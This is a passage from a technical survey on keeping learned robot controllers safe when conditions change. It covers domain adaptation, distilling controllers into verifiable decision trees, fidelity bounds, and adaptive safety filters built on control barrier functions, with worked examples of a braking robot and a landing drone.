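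Errors in the estimate can harm performance too. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) found that a controller trained with perfect values of z could perform poorly with imperfect ones. They added a third phase in which the controller trains again using the module's estimates. With the resulting controller, Cassie, a two-legged robot, walked in varied conditions. The extra training makes the controller more tolerant of estimation errors like those in the simulations, but it doesn't limit how large the errors can be on the real robot.

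### Making real and simulated images look alike to the controller

The methods so far deal mainly with dynamics. When simulated and real images differ, engineers can train one controller on demonstrations from both simulation and the real world, a method called sim-and-real co-training. The network has an encoder f, which turns an image o into a list of numbers called features, and a second part that computes commands from the features and the robot's joint positions. Mixing the data does not ensure that real and simulated images of the same situation produce similar features, so a skill demonstrated only in simulation may not transfer to the real robot.

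Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, add a training target that brings the features together. It would not be enough to make the two collections of features similar overall, since the encoder could then match a simulated gripper above a cube with a real gripper above a bin. They instead align observations and actions jointly. The cost of matching simulated sample i with real sample j is

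C(i,j) = α₁·d(f(oᵢ), f(oⱼ)) + α₂·d(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where d measures distance, a is the action, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. A method called optimal transport finds the set of matches with the lowest total cost, and training then adjusts the encoder to lower that cost further. Changing the encoder can't affect the action term, so the only way to lower the cost is to bring the features of matched images closer together. In practice, Cheng and colleagues replace the actions with the robot's own position, such as that of its gripper, because the same behaviour can produce different action values in simulation and on the real arm.

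They use about 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task but only 10–25 real ones, so many simulated situations have no real counterpart. Their version of optimal transport can leave samples from these situations partly unmatched, at a penalty. They also draw the samples from pairs of demonstrations with similar movements, which makes good matches more likely.

The tests on a real arm used starting positions, object textures or shapes that the real demonstrations lacked. With camera images, the average success rate over three tasks rose from 10% for plain co-training to 40%. The rate for placing a box in a bin rose from 30% to 70%, but the rate for fitting a square part onto a peg rose only from 0% to 10%. With point clouds, which are sets of 3D points from a depth camera, the average rose from 50% to 67%. The "up to 30%" improvement that Cheng and colleagues claim is therefore in percentage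 points. They give no error bars because real trials take so much effort.

The benefit of alignment also depended on what had changed. In simulated tests with a new table texture and unfamiliar starting positions, alignment raised success at stacking from 34% to 52%. When the camera was turned by 20° instead, success was 4% with or without alignment. Cheng and colleagues addressed only differences in images, and chose slow grasping tasks in which differences in dynamics matter less.

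Feature alignment changes the controller part of the claim because training sets new weights for both the encoder and the part that computes commands. It is meant to compensate for the shift in observations. If real and simulated images of every state produced exactly the same features, a proof of how the new controller responds to simulated images would also cover real ones. But training makes the features similar only on average over the sampled matches. An encoder that learns to ignore differences between simulated and real images might also ignore one that matters, such as the shine of a wet floor.

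### Continuing reinforcement learning on the robot

Engineers can also let the controller keep learning from its own attempts in the new environment. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this with a KUKA arm in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They first trained the controller in randomized simulations, then ran it on the real arm. After each batch of attempts on the arm, they used the rewards and costs to update the weights of the controller and of two networks that predict future reward and cost, without changing the design of any of the networks.

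The constraint again requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget. If the measured cost is clearly above the budget, the method uses the next update only to reduce the cost. If it is clearly below, the method uses the update only to increase the reward. Near the budget, the update combines a change that reduces the cost with one that increases the reward. If either change would worsen what the other improves, the method first removes the conflicting part of each.

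A second mechanism protects what the controller learned in simulation. Before moving to the real arm, Josifovski and colleagues measured how strongly the controller's choice of action depended on each weight across the randomized simulations. They then penalized changes to the important weights, so adaptation mostly changed the others.

In the first task, the arm used two joints to reach one of four targets and stay there. If a joint reached its safety limit, the attempt ended early and incurred a cost. The controller adapted to one target at a time, over ten updates of ten attempts each, with a budget one tenth as large as in simulation. Josifovski and colleagues compared versions with and without the cost, and with and without protection of important weights. Only the version with both had a better combined score over all four targets than the unadapted controller. The version with the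 cost but no protection adapted faster, but it became too specialized and did much worse at first when the target changed. The arm was safer partly because it slowed down near targets or kept away from one close to a joint limit, which made it worse at the task.

The second task was to grasp a 5 cm box on a stand without a collision. After 100 attempts with the box in one position, success on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost fell from a small value to 0.0. These figures come from five training runs. The multiples of 20% suggest that each run contributed one grasp, in which case the number of successes rose from one to three.

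Each update changes the controller that the claim covers, so the reaching task produced 40 controllers in succession. Gao and colleagues advise in *Physical AI* that new weights need validation before release. But in this kind of training, each new controller has to move the real arm to collect the next batch of data, so validation would have to happen between updates. Fine-tuning a VLA on new demonstrations also replaces the controller, but engineers can test the result before installing it. Tightening the budget changed the requirement too, though it made the requirement safer. Josifovski and colleagues assume that real conditions stay within the ranges used in simulation, and their method can't detect when conditions fall outside those ranges.

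### Why better performance is not evidence of safety

The clearest example comes from the versions that Josifovski and colleagues trained on reward alone. The reward for the current target went up, but the arm learned to speed up, overshot the target and ran into its joint limits, and further training did not correct this. Someone who looked only at the reward would have concluded that the adaptation had worked.

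A success rate can mislead in the same way even when a collision counts as a failure. Suppose the braking robot makes deliveries on the good floor. At 2 m/s it never hits anything but arrives late 10% of the time. After adaptation it drives at 2.5 m/s and is never late. In one delivery out of 100, an obstacle appears 0.6 m ahead. The old controller could stop in time, but the new one drives too fast and hits the obstacle. The success rate rises from 90% to 99%, while collisions rise from none to one in 100 deliveries. A test of ten deliveries would have about a 90% chance of showing no collisions.

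Adaptation can also lead people to use a robot in more places. Once a robot that used to fall on oily floors can walk on them, its owner may send it across the workshop, where it can encounter people, ramps and machines that the original safety check did not cover.

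## Rules distilled from a controller, and how a shift breaks them

Engineers distil a trained network into rules, usually a decision tree, because the rules are easier to check. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that each compare an input with a number, for example to see whether a drone is more than 0.5 m above the ground. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf that holds a command. A person can read a small tree from top to bottom. Every state that leads to a given leaf gets the same command, so a program can check a larger tree leaf by leaf, whereas a neural network has no such list of cases to check.

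Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, measured how much this helps in the video game Pong. They timed the calculation of how far the inputs could change before the controller chose a different action. For a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves), the calculation took less than three seconds at each of five states. For a neural network, the verification program Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

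If the tree itself controls the robot, a proof about the tree applies directly. But a tree small enough to check may be a poor controller. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) limited their trees to 1,024 leaves. The tree nearly matched the network on cart-pole, a simple task in which a cart balances a pole (488 against 500), but scored much lower on a simulated running robot (5,023 against 8,898) and a simulated two-legged walker (1,815 against 3,917). Bastani and colleagues kept nearly all of the reward on a similar running task (4,014 against 4,189), but their tree had 9,757 nodes, far too many for a person to read.

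When the tree performs too poorly, engineers can leave the network in control and use the tree only to describe it. The value of the proof then depends on how closely the tree and the network agree.

### Fidelity, and why small errors can grow

Fidelity is the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same command:

fidelity = (states in D where the commands match) / (all states in D)

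D is a set of recorded states, which engineers usually collect in the source domain. A fidelity of 99% therefore means 99% agreement on states like those, and common states count for more than rare ones. If people are close to the robot in 1% of the recorded states, a tree can have a fidelity of 99% and still disagree with the controller every time a person is close.

Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which copying the teacher more closely earns less reward. A controller moves along a corridor with a large prize near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher gets the large prize by going left and then making one turn. A student that always goes left matches the teacher everywhere except at the turn, so it has high fidelity but gets no prize. One that always goes right earns nearly the full reward, even though it almost never matches the teacher.

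If the tree controls the robot, the T²ε bound for imitation learning limits the cost of its errors, with the network as the expert and the tree as its student. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, apply it to trees. A simple version of the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that, in the states the network visits, the tree disagrees with it with probability at most ε at each step. An episode has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1.
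2. Until the first disagreement, both controllers give the same commands, so the robot visits the same states with either. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε.
3. After that, the robot may be in states where the tree had no training data. In the worst case, it incurs the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which adds up to T − t + 1.
4. Adding up over all the steps gives an expected extra cost of at most ε·T(T+1)/2, which is never more than T²ε.

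With a fidelity of 99.9%, the limit from step 4 is about 5 for a 100-step episode and about 20 for a 200-step one. If the tree could always return to familiar states within five steps, the limits would be about 0.5 and 1.

The same thing can happen in a proof when the network controls the robot. The proof follows the tree's commands through a model of the dynamics, so after one wrong command its predicted path may diverge from the real robot's path. A domain shift makes this worse, because the robot can then start in unfamiliar states without any earlier mistake.

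### How VIPER fits a tree

Bastani and colleagues designed an algorithm called VIPER that collects training data in the states the tree itself reaches. It works in rounds:

1. Run the current student in the simulator and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network runs instead.
2. Label each recorded state with the action that the network would choose there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
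3. Draw a new training set from all the data, choosing states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
4. Fit a new decision tree to this training set, and return to step 1.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in validation. The weight of a state s in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect if the robot takes action a and then follows the network, V(s) is the total if it follows the network from the start, and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose V is 10 in an empty aisle and also 10 next to a person. In the aisle the worst action lowers the total to 9, but next to the person it causes a collision and lowers it to −90. The weights are 1 and 100, so VIPER draws the state next to the person 100 times as often.

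The weighting also keeps trees small. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while an earlier method that treats all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

For a related algorithm with a convex training loss, Bastani and colleagues prove that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T times the weighted training error. The proof doesn't extend to decision trees, whose training loss isn't convex, so for trees VIPER is a heuristic. VIPER also collects all its states in the source simulator. Running the student there adds the states that its own mistakes lead to, but not those that a new building or a heavier load would lead to.

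### What the proofs on Pong and cart-pole covered

Bastani and colleagues had no model of the original Pong's dynamics, so they could not prove that their tree always wins the game. They instead built a toy version in which the ball bounces off three walls and the player guards the fourth side with a paddle. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that, like the network, played perfectly in tests.

The tree cannot lose if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Bastani and colleagues checked this condition with Z3, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints, and found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tests had not revealed this fault, and distillation had probably introduced it, since the network did not have it.

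They found two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the problem region. The other left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 4 to 4.5 units on each side of its centre. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

On cart-pole, a tree with one test and two leaves kept the pole up for all 200 steps. The proof covered only the first ten steps, from starting states close to upright, and used a linear approximation of the dynamics.

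### Three ways in which a shift breaks a distilled rule

Each of these proofs concerns one tree in one set of dynamics. Suppose that a neural network lands a 1 kg delivery drone, and that engineers have distilled it into this tree:

- Height above 0.5 m: descend at 2 m/s.
- Height 0.5 m or less: apply full thrust until the drone hovers.

The rotors can produce 14.8 N of thrust, so at full thrust the drone slows down at about 5 m/s² and, ignoring any delay, needs 0.40 m to stop. The engineers prove that the tree always stops the drone above the pad. The network, rather than the tree, flies the drone. In the source domain, the network also switches to full thrust at 0.5 m, so the tree's fidelity is 100%.

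The tree can fail when the drone enters states missing from the data used to fit it. The network also receives the brightness of the camera image, but every recorded landing was in daylight, so the tree has no test for brightness. At night, the network waits until 0.3 m to apply full thrust, and the real drone hits the pad even though the proof still shows a safe landing.

A different failure occurs when engineers adapt the network but keep the old tree. If they fine-tune the network with a reward for shorter flights and it learns to wait until 0.35 m, the tree still describes the network as it was before fine-tuning.

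Finally, even if the tree matches the network perfectly, the proof may still rely on the drone's old dynamics. With a 200 g parcel on board, the same thrust slows the drone at only about 2.5 m/s², so it needs 0.79 m to stop.

| Change | Tree applies full thrust at | Network applies full thrust at | Distance needed | Result with the network in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.40 m | Stops 0.10 m above the pad |
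| Landing at night | 0.50 m | 0.30 m | 0.40 m | Hits at 1.0 m/s |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.50 m | 0.35 m | 0.40 m | Hits at 0.7 m/s |
| 200 g parcel | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.79 m | Hits at 1.2 m/s |

Engineers can detect the problems with night landings and fine-tuning by measuring fidelity again on states from the new domain, using the network that is now in control. They also have to look at where the tree and the network disagree, not only how often. In a night descent from 10 m, the two disagree for 0.1 s out of about 5 s, so fidelity is still 98%. Measuring fidelity can't detect the problem with the parcel, because the two controllers agree everywhere.

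The repairs differ too. For night landings, engineers need to add night-time states to the data and refit the tree, and after fine-tuning they need to distil the new network. Neither step makes the drone safer, but each produces an accurate tree, on which the proof will fail and so reveal the danger. With the parcel, they can keep the tree but must repeat the proof with the new mass. The proof depends on the model in the toy Pong game as well, where the same tree can lose with the shorter paddle but never loses with the longer one.

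### Converting a network into a tree exactly

Engineers can avoid the problem of missing states by calculating the tree from the network's weights instead of fitting it to data. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks that choose from a fixed list of actions and have ReLU hidden units. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then returns that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

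Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is a linear formula. The algorithm therefore adds tests to the tree for whether a unit outputs zero. Further tests compare the network's final outputs, and each leaf gives the action with the largest one. The algorithm omits any test whose answer follows from earlier ones. The tree chooses the same action as the network for every possible input, so its fidelity is 100% on any set of states.

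Chang and colleagues use the tree for the proof and let the network control the system. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network directly on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and twice as fast on cart-pole. Both are small problems with a handful of inputs. The tests in an exact tree are also harder to read than "height above 0.5 m", because each one can combine all the inputs.

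An exact tree for the drone would include the effect of brightness, and a proof that covered dark images would show the drone's delayed thrust at night. But exact conversion solves only the problem of states missing from the data. Engineers would have to convert the new weights after fine-tuning, and they could not learn a parcel's mass by converting the network.

### Trees for a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied distillation to a team of five simulated drones. The drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, send each other short coded messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal fitted one tree per drone, each with about 1,800 tests. When the trees used 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, their average fidelity was 97.9%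 on 20,000 examples held out from training. With the raw observations, fidelity was 78.2%.

They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random steps. The model sometimes replaces a tree's command with a random one, to allow for disagreement between the tree and the network. Checking all five drones together would take too long, so they checked each of the ten pairs separately, using recorded runs to model the other drones, and added up the collision probabilities.

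The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five about safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The two requirements it missed were capturing all the targets in time with a probability of at least 50% (it reached 43.8%) and dividing the work into distinct roles.

These results are not a proof about the networks. If a tree disagrees with its network in 2.1% of states, the worst-case bound over 200 steps adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the collision probability, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. For this bound to keep collisions below 1%, fidelity would have to be at least 99.9965%. The estimates for the pairs are also uncertain. For a team of seven, Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these estimates could add as much as 1.68 percentage points. By their own numbers, the total could therefore be about 2%, although they say it would still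 be well below the limit of 1%.

The best evidence about the networks is a direct test in which Farooq and Iqbal ran them for 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, slightly fewer than predicted from the trees. One likely reason for the close match is that only 7% of the disagreements between tree and network occurred when another drone was within two cells. Most (68%) occurred when at least three other drones were within communication range.

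The guarantee assumes that the drones start at random positions across the grid. For other starting positions, such as a tight cluster, Farooq and Iqbal suggest changing the positions in the PRISM model and repeating the verification with the same trees. But a cluster would put the drones in the crowded states where the trees are least accurate, so engineers should measure fidelity there before relying on the new result.

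Bastani and colleagues, Ringer and Tokic, and Farooq and Iqbal tested their trees in simulation. None measured fidelity on a physical robot before and after a change of domain, so their work doesn't show how quickly it falls on a real robot. Engineers who rely on a distilled tree have to measure this themselves. They can do so without letting the tree control the robot, by recording states in the new domain and comparing the tree's commands with the learned controller's.

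### Rules that people extend or revise

A decision tree gives a command in every state, even one unlike anything in its training data. Engineers can instead extract separate rules that together cover only some states. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that extracts such rules and uses them to look for gaps in what a network has learned.

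LEGIBLE first runs the network for 600 episodes and searches for patterns in its choices. In the video game Pac-Man, it might find the rule "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". LEGIBLE keeps a rule if it is at least 90% accurate and applies in at least 1% of cases. People then supply relations that should hold in the environment, such as that rotating the map by 90° should also rotate the correct action. LEGIBLE uses these to derive further rules, such as "don't go east if there is a wall to the east". Finally, it runs the network again, letting the rules override its choices. If the score improves significantly, the network had probably learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in an equivalent one.

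Tappler and colleagues tested LEGIBLE in six Pac-Man levels and five simulated driving environments. Between 5% and 16% of the rule sets exposed a weakness, depending on the environment, though the lowest figure could be partly due to chance. In three of the driving environments, random rules exposed more weaknesses than LEGIBLE did. Enforcing combinations of the useful rules raised the average score in every environment, from 48 to 194 in one driving task but only from 11.5 to 12.7 in another.

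Those scores measure reward rather than safety, and Tappler and colleagues did not change the environments after extracting the rules. A shift could also invalidate the relations that people supply. For example, a rule that treats left and right alike may suit a four-legged robot whose legs all move freely but not one with a restricted front leg.

None of these methods revises a rule for a new setting. *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026) introduces NeSyCR, which does something close to this but starts from a video of someone performing a task, not from a trained controller. A vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and produces text) turns the video into a list of steps. Each step has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which should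 be true after it. For example, putting an object in a drawer requires the drawer to be open.

The model then describes the new scene in the same terms, and a separate program simulates the steps from that description. When a precondition fails or a step would not have the intended effect, the model proposes a replacement, and the program checks it too. Once the revised steps lead to the goal, the model turns them into code for the robot.

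In a test on a real arm, the video showed a person putting objects into two side-by-side drawers. The robot's drawers stood at right angles, so each could open only when the other was closed. NeSyCR succeeded in 87.5% of trials, compared with 50% for each of two other methods that adapt the steps and 0% for one that does not. The margins of error that Kim and colleagues report imply eight trials per method, so NeSyCR's lead over the 50% methods is three trials. Their headline improvement of 31.14 percentage points over the strongest rival matches the simple average of a 24.77-point gain in 440 simulated scenarios and a 37.5-point gain on the arm, which gives the few real trials as much weight as all the simulated ones.

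When Kim and colleagues stopped checking the replacement steps, success in one set of simulated tasks fell from 68% to 50%. The checks therefore help, but they are only as reliable as the model's description of the scene, and they cover facts such as "the drawer is open", not forces or distances. For the drone with the parcel, the step "apply full thrust at 0.5 m" would pass such a check unless someone had included a mass limit in the preconditions.

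## Safety filters when the dynamics change

A safety filter applies the same check to every command, whichever controller issued it, so it is attractive for a controller that engineers keep adapting. But the check relies on a model of the dynamics, which can become wrong when the robot moves to a new environment.

### The condition a command must meet

Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a function h of the state x with two properties. It is zero or more only in states that count as safe, and from each of those states at least one available command keeps it from falling below zero. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, write the condition on a command u as

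∇h(x)·F(x,u,d) ≥ −γ·h(x), for the worst disturbance d

Here F is the rate at which the state changes, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. h may fall quickly when it is large, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. The constant γ sets how fast the filter lets h approach zero.

For a robot that acts in discrete steps, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, use a version that is easier to calculate by hand:

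h(F(x,u)) ≥ (1−α)·h(x)

F(x,u) is now the predicted next state, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, h may lose at most half its value in one step.

At every step the filter solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ‖u − u_c‖² subject to the condition above and the limits of the motors

where u_c is the controller's command. If u_c already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it finds the nearest command that does. For many robots the condition is linear in u, and a computer can solve the problem more than 100 times per second.

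For the braking robot, a suitable function is the distance D to the obstacle minus the distance the robot needs to stop:

h = D − v·t − v²/(2μg)

The distance D alone would not work. When the robot is 10 cm from a wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, D is still positive, but no command can stop the robot in time.

Suppose the filter assumes a friction coefficient of 0.6, with α = 0.5 and steps of 0.1 s. When the robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 0.8 m from the obstacle, h is 0.26 m. If the robot keeps that speed for one step, h falls to 0.06 m, less than the 0.13 m the condition requires. The filter therefore slows the robot to about 1.84 m/s, the nearest speed that meets the condition.

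### How a filter can approve a fatal command

Suppose the same robot is 1 m from the obstacle on a wet floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2. The filter still uses 0.6, so it calculates h as 0.46 m now and 0.26 m after another step at full speed. The condition requires only 0.23 m, so the filter approves the command. The robot actually needs 1.22 m to stop, and the true value of h is −0.22 m. Braking at once would have led to a collision at 0.93 m/s, and the extra step raises the impact speed to 1.28 m/s.

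The friction coefficient appears in the prediction F and also in h, because h includes a braking distance. Correcting only the prediction would leave the filter with the wrong boundary between safe and unsafe states.

Tonkens and colleagues distinguish several ways a candidate function can be wrong. It is invalid if, in some state it classifies as safe, no command can keep h from falling below zero. It is unsafe if it classifies a failure as safe, and conservative if it makes the filter intervene needlessly. The braking robot's function becomes invalid on the wet floor. It would become unsafe if someone left a pallet in the aisle and D did not include the pallet. A function calculated for the wet floor would be valid but conservative on a dry one.

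### Three repairs for the braking robot

Engineers who know only that friction lies between 0.2 and 0.6 can build the filter for the worst case. The robot then always starts braking 1.22 m from an obstacle, even on a floor with better grip, and that distance stays the same however much the robot drives.

Alternatively, the filter can use measurements to narrow the friction range. If they show that friction is between 0.35 and 0.45, the robot can wait until it is 0.78 m from the obstacle before braking. But AL-Sunni and colleagues point out that robust adaptive filters usually assume the unknown value is constant, so they shrink the range as measurements accumulate and don't widen it again when the floor changes. A robot that reaches a wet patch while still relying on the old range will hit the obstacle at 1.31 m/s.

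The third option is to estimate friction from recent measurements only, so the range can move or widen. This works if the new measurements arrive while the robot still has enough room to stop.

| Range of friction the filter uses | Robot brakes at | Real friction 0.4 | Real friction drops to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2–0.6 | 1.22 m | Stops 0.51 m short | Stops just in time |
| 0.35–0.45, never widened | 0.78 m | Stops 0.07 m short | Hits at 1.31 m/s |
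| 0.35–0.45, updated from recent data | 0.78 m, or 1.22 m after an update | Stops 0.07 m short | Stops only if the update comes at least 1.22 m away |

### The margin for model error

An estimate always has some error, and the filter can allow for it by tightening the condition. If the real value of h after a step can be lower than the predicted value by at most ε, the filter should require

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1−α)·h(x) + ε

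The real value is then at least (1−α)·h(x), so the original condition holds on the real robot. If the braking robot's estimate of 0.40 could be 0.05 too high, the robot might need 0.78 m to stop instead of 0.71 m, so the filter has to add a 7 cm margin.

Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, calculate ε for a learned model. Their method, SafeDPA, extends the idea behind Rapid Motor Adaptation, in which a network estimates a few numbers z from recent movements. In simplified form, the margin must exceed

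P·[e_f + e_g·A + e_z·(L_f + L_g·A)]

P measures how steeply h changes with the state. The errors e_f and e_g are those of the model's predictions of how the robot moves by itself and how commands affect it, and A is the size of the largest command. The last term covers the error e_z in the estimate z, multiplied by how strongly the predictions depend on z. (Xiao and colleagues add ε in the filter's condition but subtract it in the statement of their theorem. Only adding it protects the robot.)

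SafeDPA has four phases:

1. In simulation, train a model of the dynamics together with an encoder that compresses properties such as drag into z. Then train a controller that also uses z.
2. Still in simulation, train a second network to estimate z from recent states and commands.
3. Fine-tune the dynamics model and the estimator, but not the controller, on a small amount of real data.
4. Run the controller on the robot, with a filter that uses the fine-tuned model.

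Xiao and colleagues found that an encoder trained on reward, as in Rapid Motor Adaptation, did not capture enough information to predict the dynamics accurately, so they trained theirs on prediction error instead.

SafeDPA was tested on a one-tenth-scale race car that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The simulated data contained 20 million steps. The real data contained 0.1% as many, or about 17 minutes at 20 commands per second, all recorded while the car drove in circles with nothing attached. In the tests, the car sometimes dragged a cardboard box or a chair, which appeared in neither dataset. The baseline without a filter was Rapid Motor Adaptation, trained with a penalty for collisions.

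| Load | Safety rate without a filter | With a filter, no real data | With a filter and real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 34% | 75% |
| Box | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Chair | 25% | 45% | 100% |

Fine-tuning made the predictions of the filter's model about ten times as accurate, and the average safety rate rose from 50% to 88%. The controller stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the model's accuracy affects safety. The rates in the table give an increase of about 165% over the method without a filter, not the 300% stated in the abstract.

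A filter that met all the theorem's assumptions would have prevented every collision. The theorem requires error limits that hold for every state, command and condition, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that exact limits are hard to find. They suggest estimating ε statistically from the fine-tuning data. But we can't tell from data on a car with nothing attached how large the error will be when it drags a chair, and the car's safety rate was lowest with no load.

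Engineers can also measure the error while the robot works. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, add a learned correction d̂ to a known model and use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn recent errors into a limit D that holds with a chosen probability. If each component of the correction can be wrong by D, the worst effect on the rate of change of h is

D·(sum of |∂h/∂xᵢ| over the components of the state)

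and the filter reserves this much. When predictions get worse, D grows and the robot becomes more cautious. The filter runs 100 times per second, but D is updated only 10 times and the correction only twice. Pan and colleagues blame such training delays for safety violations in earlier adaptive filters. The growing limit helps to cover the delay, although it too depends on errors that the robot has already made.

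### Choosing among candidate models

Instead of learning a correction, a filter can keep a large set of ready-made models and choose among them. LBA-CBF, the method of AL-Sunni and colleagues, does this at every step:

1. Give the last measured state and command to each model, and compare its prediction with what happened.
2. Add up each model's squared errors over the last W steps.
3. Keep every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest total.
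4. Find the command nearest to the controller's that meets the barrier condition for all the models kept.

After W new steps, the filter no longer uses measurements from before a change. It uses only the best-fitting model when η = 0. A larger η lets it keep more models, and when η is very large, it keeps them all and becomes a fixed worst-case filter.

For the braking robot, choosing the model that fits best may not be enough. While the robot rolls at a steady speed, models with friction coefficients of 0.2 and 0.6 predict the same movement, so which one fits best depends on sensor noise. Allowing a small tolerance in the fit would keep both models, and the robot would leave enough room to stop on the more slippery floor.

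AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe under four conditions:

- The set always contains a model whose prediction of h is no more optimistic than reality.
- The tolerance is large enough to keep that model.
- At least one command within the motors' limits satisfies all the models kept.
- The change in dynamics does not by itself put the robot in a state from which it can't recover.

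A robot that rolls onto a wet floor at 2 m/s with an obstacle 1 m ahead violates the last condition. Even a filter that identified the new floor immediately could not prevent the collision. The tolerance is also a problem, because the filter cannot determine how large it must be. AL-Sunni and colleagues chose the value by experiment.

They simulated a drone that flew through five gates with 30% extra mass, while the wind reversed direction three times without warning. LBA-CBF used 11,341 models and the last 0.1 s of data. Each filter had the same 26 starting positions:

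| Filter | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model without wind or payload | 46% | 0% |
| Fixed worst case | 100% | 0% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% |
| L1 adaptive | 69% | 92% |
| Robust adaptive | 88% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% |

The worst-case filter avoided collisions only because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 s and never came back. AL-Sunni and colleagues applied the filter's condition to the drone's thrust but not to its tilt, so this result doesn't show that every worst-case filter is useless. The three adaptive baselines were also at a disadvantage because they treated the disturbance as an extra force, whereas the models in LBA-CBF included the payload's effect on the response to commands. LBA-CBF succeeded in all 26 trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level.

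The perfect score came with η = 0. Raising this tolerance to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm. The physical tests nevertheless all used η = 0, partly to save computing time. In eight flights past an obstacle with a fan blowing, a small drone using LBA-CBF never crossed the safety boundary, while with a fixed model in the same filter it crossed in six. With LBA-CBF, the drone also stayed safe while carrying a swinging payload and after someone cut the rope in flight.

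### Recomputing the barrier function

LBA-CBF changes the model but relies on engineers to supply a suitable h. Tonkens and colleagues instead correct h itself, with a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It calculates from which states a robot can stay safe forever, even against the worst disturbance within a stated limit. One form of the calculation stores h for a grid of states and repeats the update

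h_new(x) = h(x) + Δ·min{0, R(x)}

where R(x) is the fastest rate at which the best command can make h rise against the worst disturbance, and Δ is a short time step. If R(x) is negative, even the best command can't stop h from falling, so the update lowers h at that state. When no value changes any more, every state that still has h ≥ 0 has a command that keeps it there.

The braking robot's function h, built for a friction coefficient of 0.6, can be updated for the wet floor. At 2 m/s on that floor, h falls by 1.1 m per second even under full braking. An update with Δ = 0.1 s therefore lowers h by 0.11 m in that state, and further updates lower it until the function suits the new floor.

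The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this calculation usually works only for systems with fewer than six variables. Tonkens and colleagues save time by starting from the old function, even if it is slightly unsafe. Their first method, RefineCBF, updates the whole grid, and its faster successor, HJ-Patch, makes local updates. The researchers prove that both methods recover a safe function and that each update can make the function safer. On real ground vehicles and drones, the methods adapted to new obstacles and wind while the robots were moving.

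The robot still has to sense the change, and the guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within the stated limit. Until the updates finish, the filter uses a function that may be wrong. A walking robot with 12 joints has far too many state variables for a full grid, so its engineers would have to use a simpler model or a learned approximation.

### A safety critic for vision-language-action models

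Nobody can easily write down a barrier function for the camera images that a VLA receives. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train a network called a safety critic to estimate one. For an image o and an action a, the critic Q learns to satisfy

Q(o,a) = (1−γ)·ℓ(o) + γ·min{ℓ(o), best Q after the next image}

where ℓ is the current safety margin, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. Because of the minimum, one dangerous moment later on is enough to lower Q, and a long safe stretch can't compensate for it.

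ℓ comes from another vision-language model's answers to questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. Tayal and Nambi calibrate the answers with one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. When Q is above a threshold, training improves only the reward. Below the threshold, training ignores the reward and adjusts the VLA towards actions with a higher Q.

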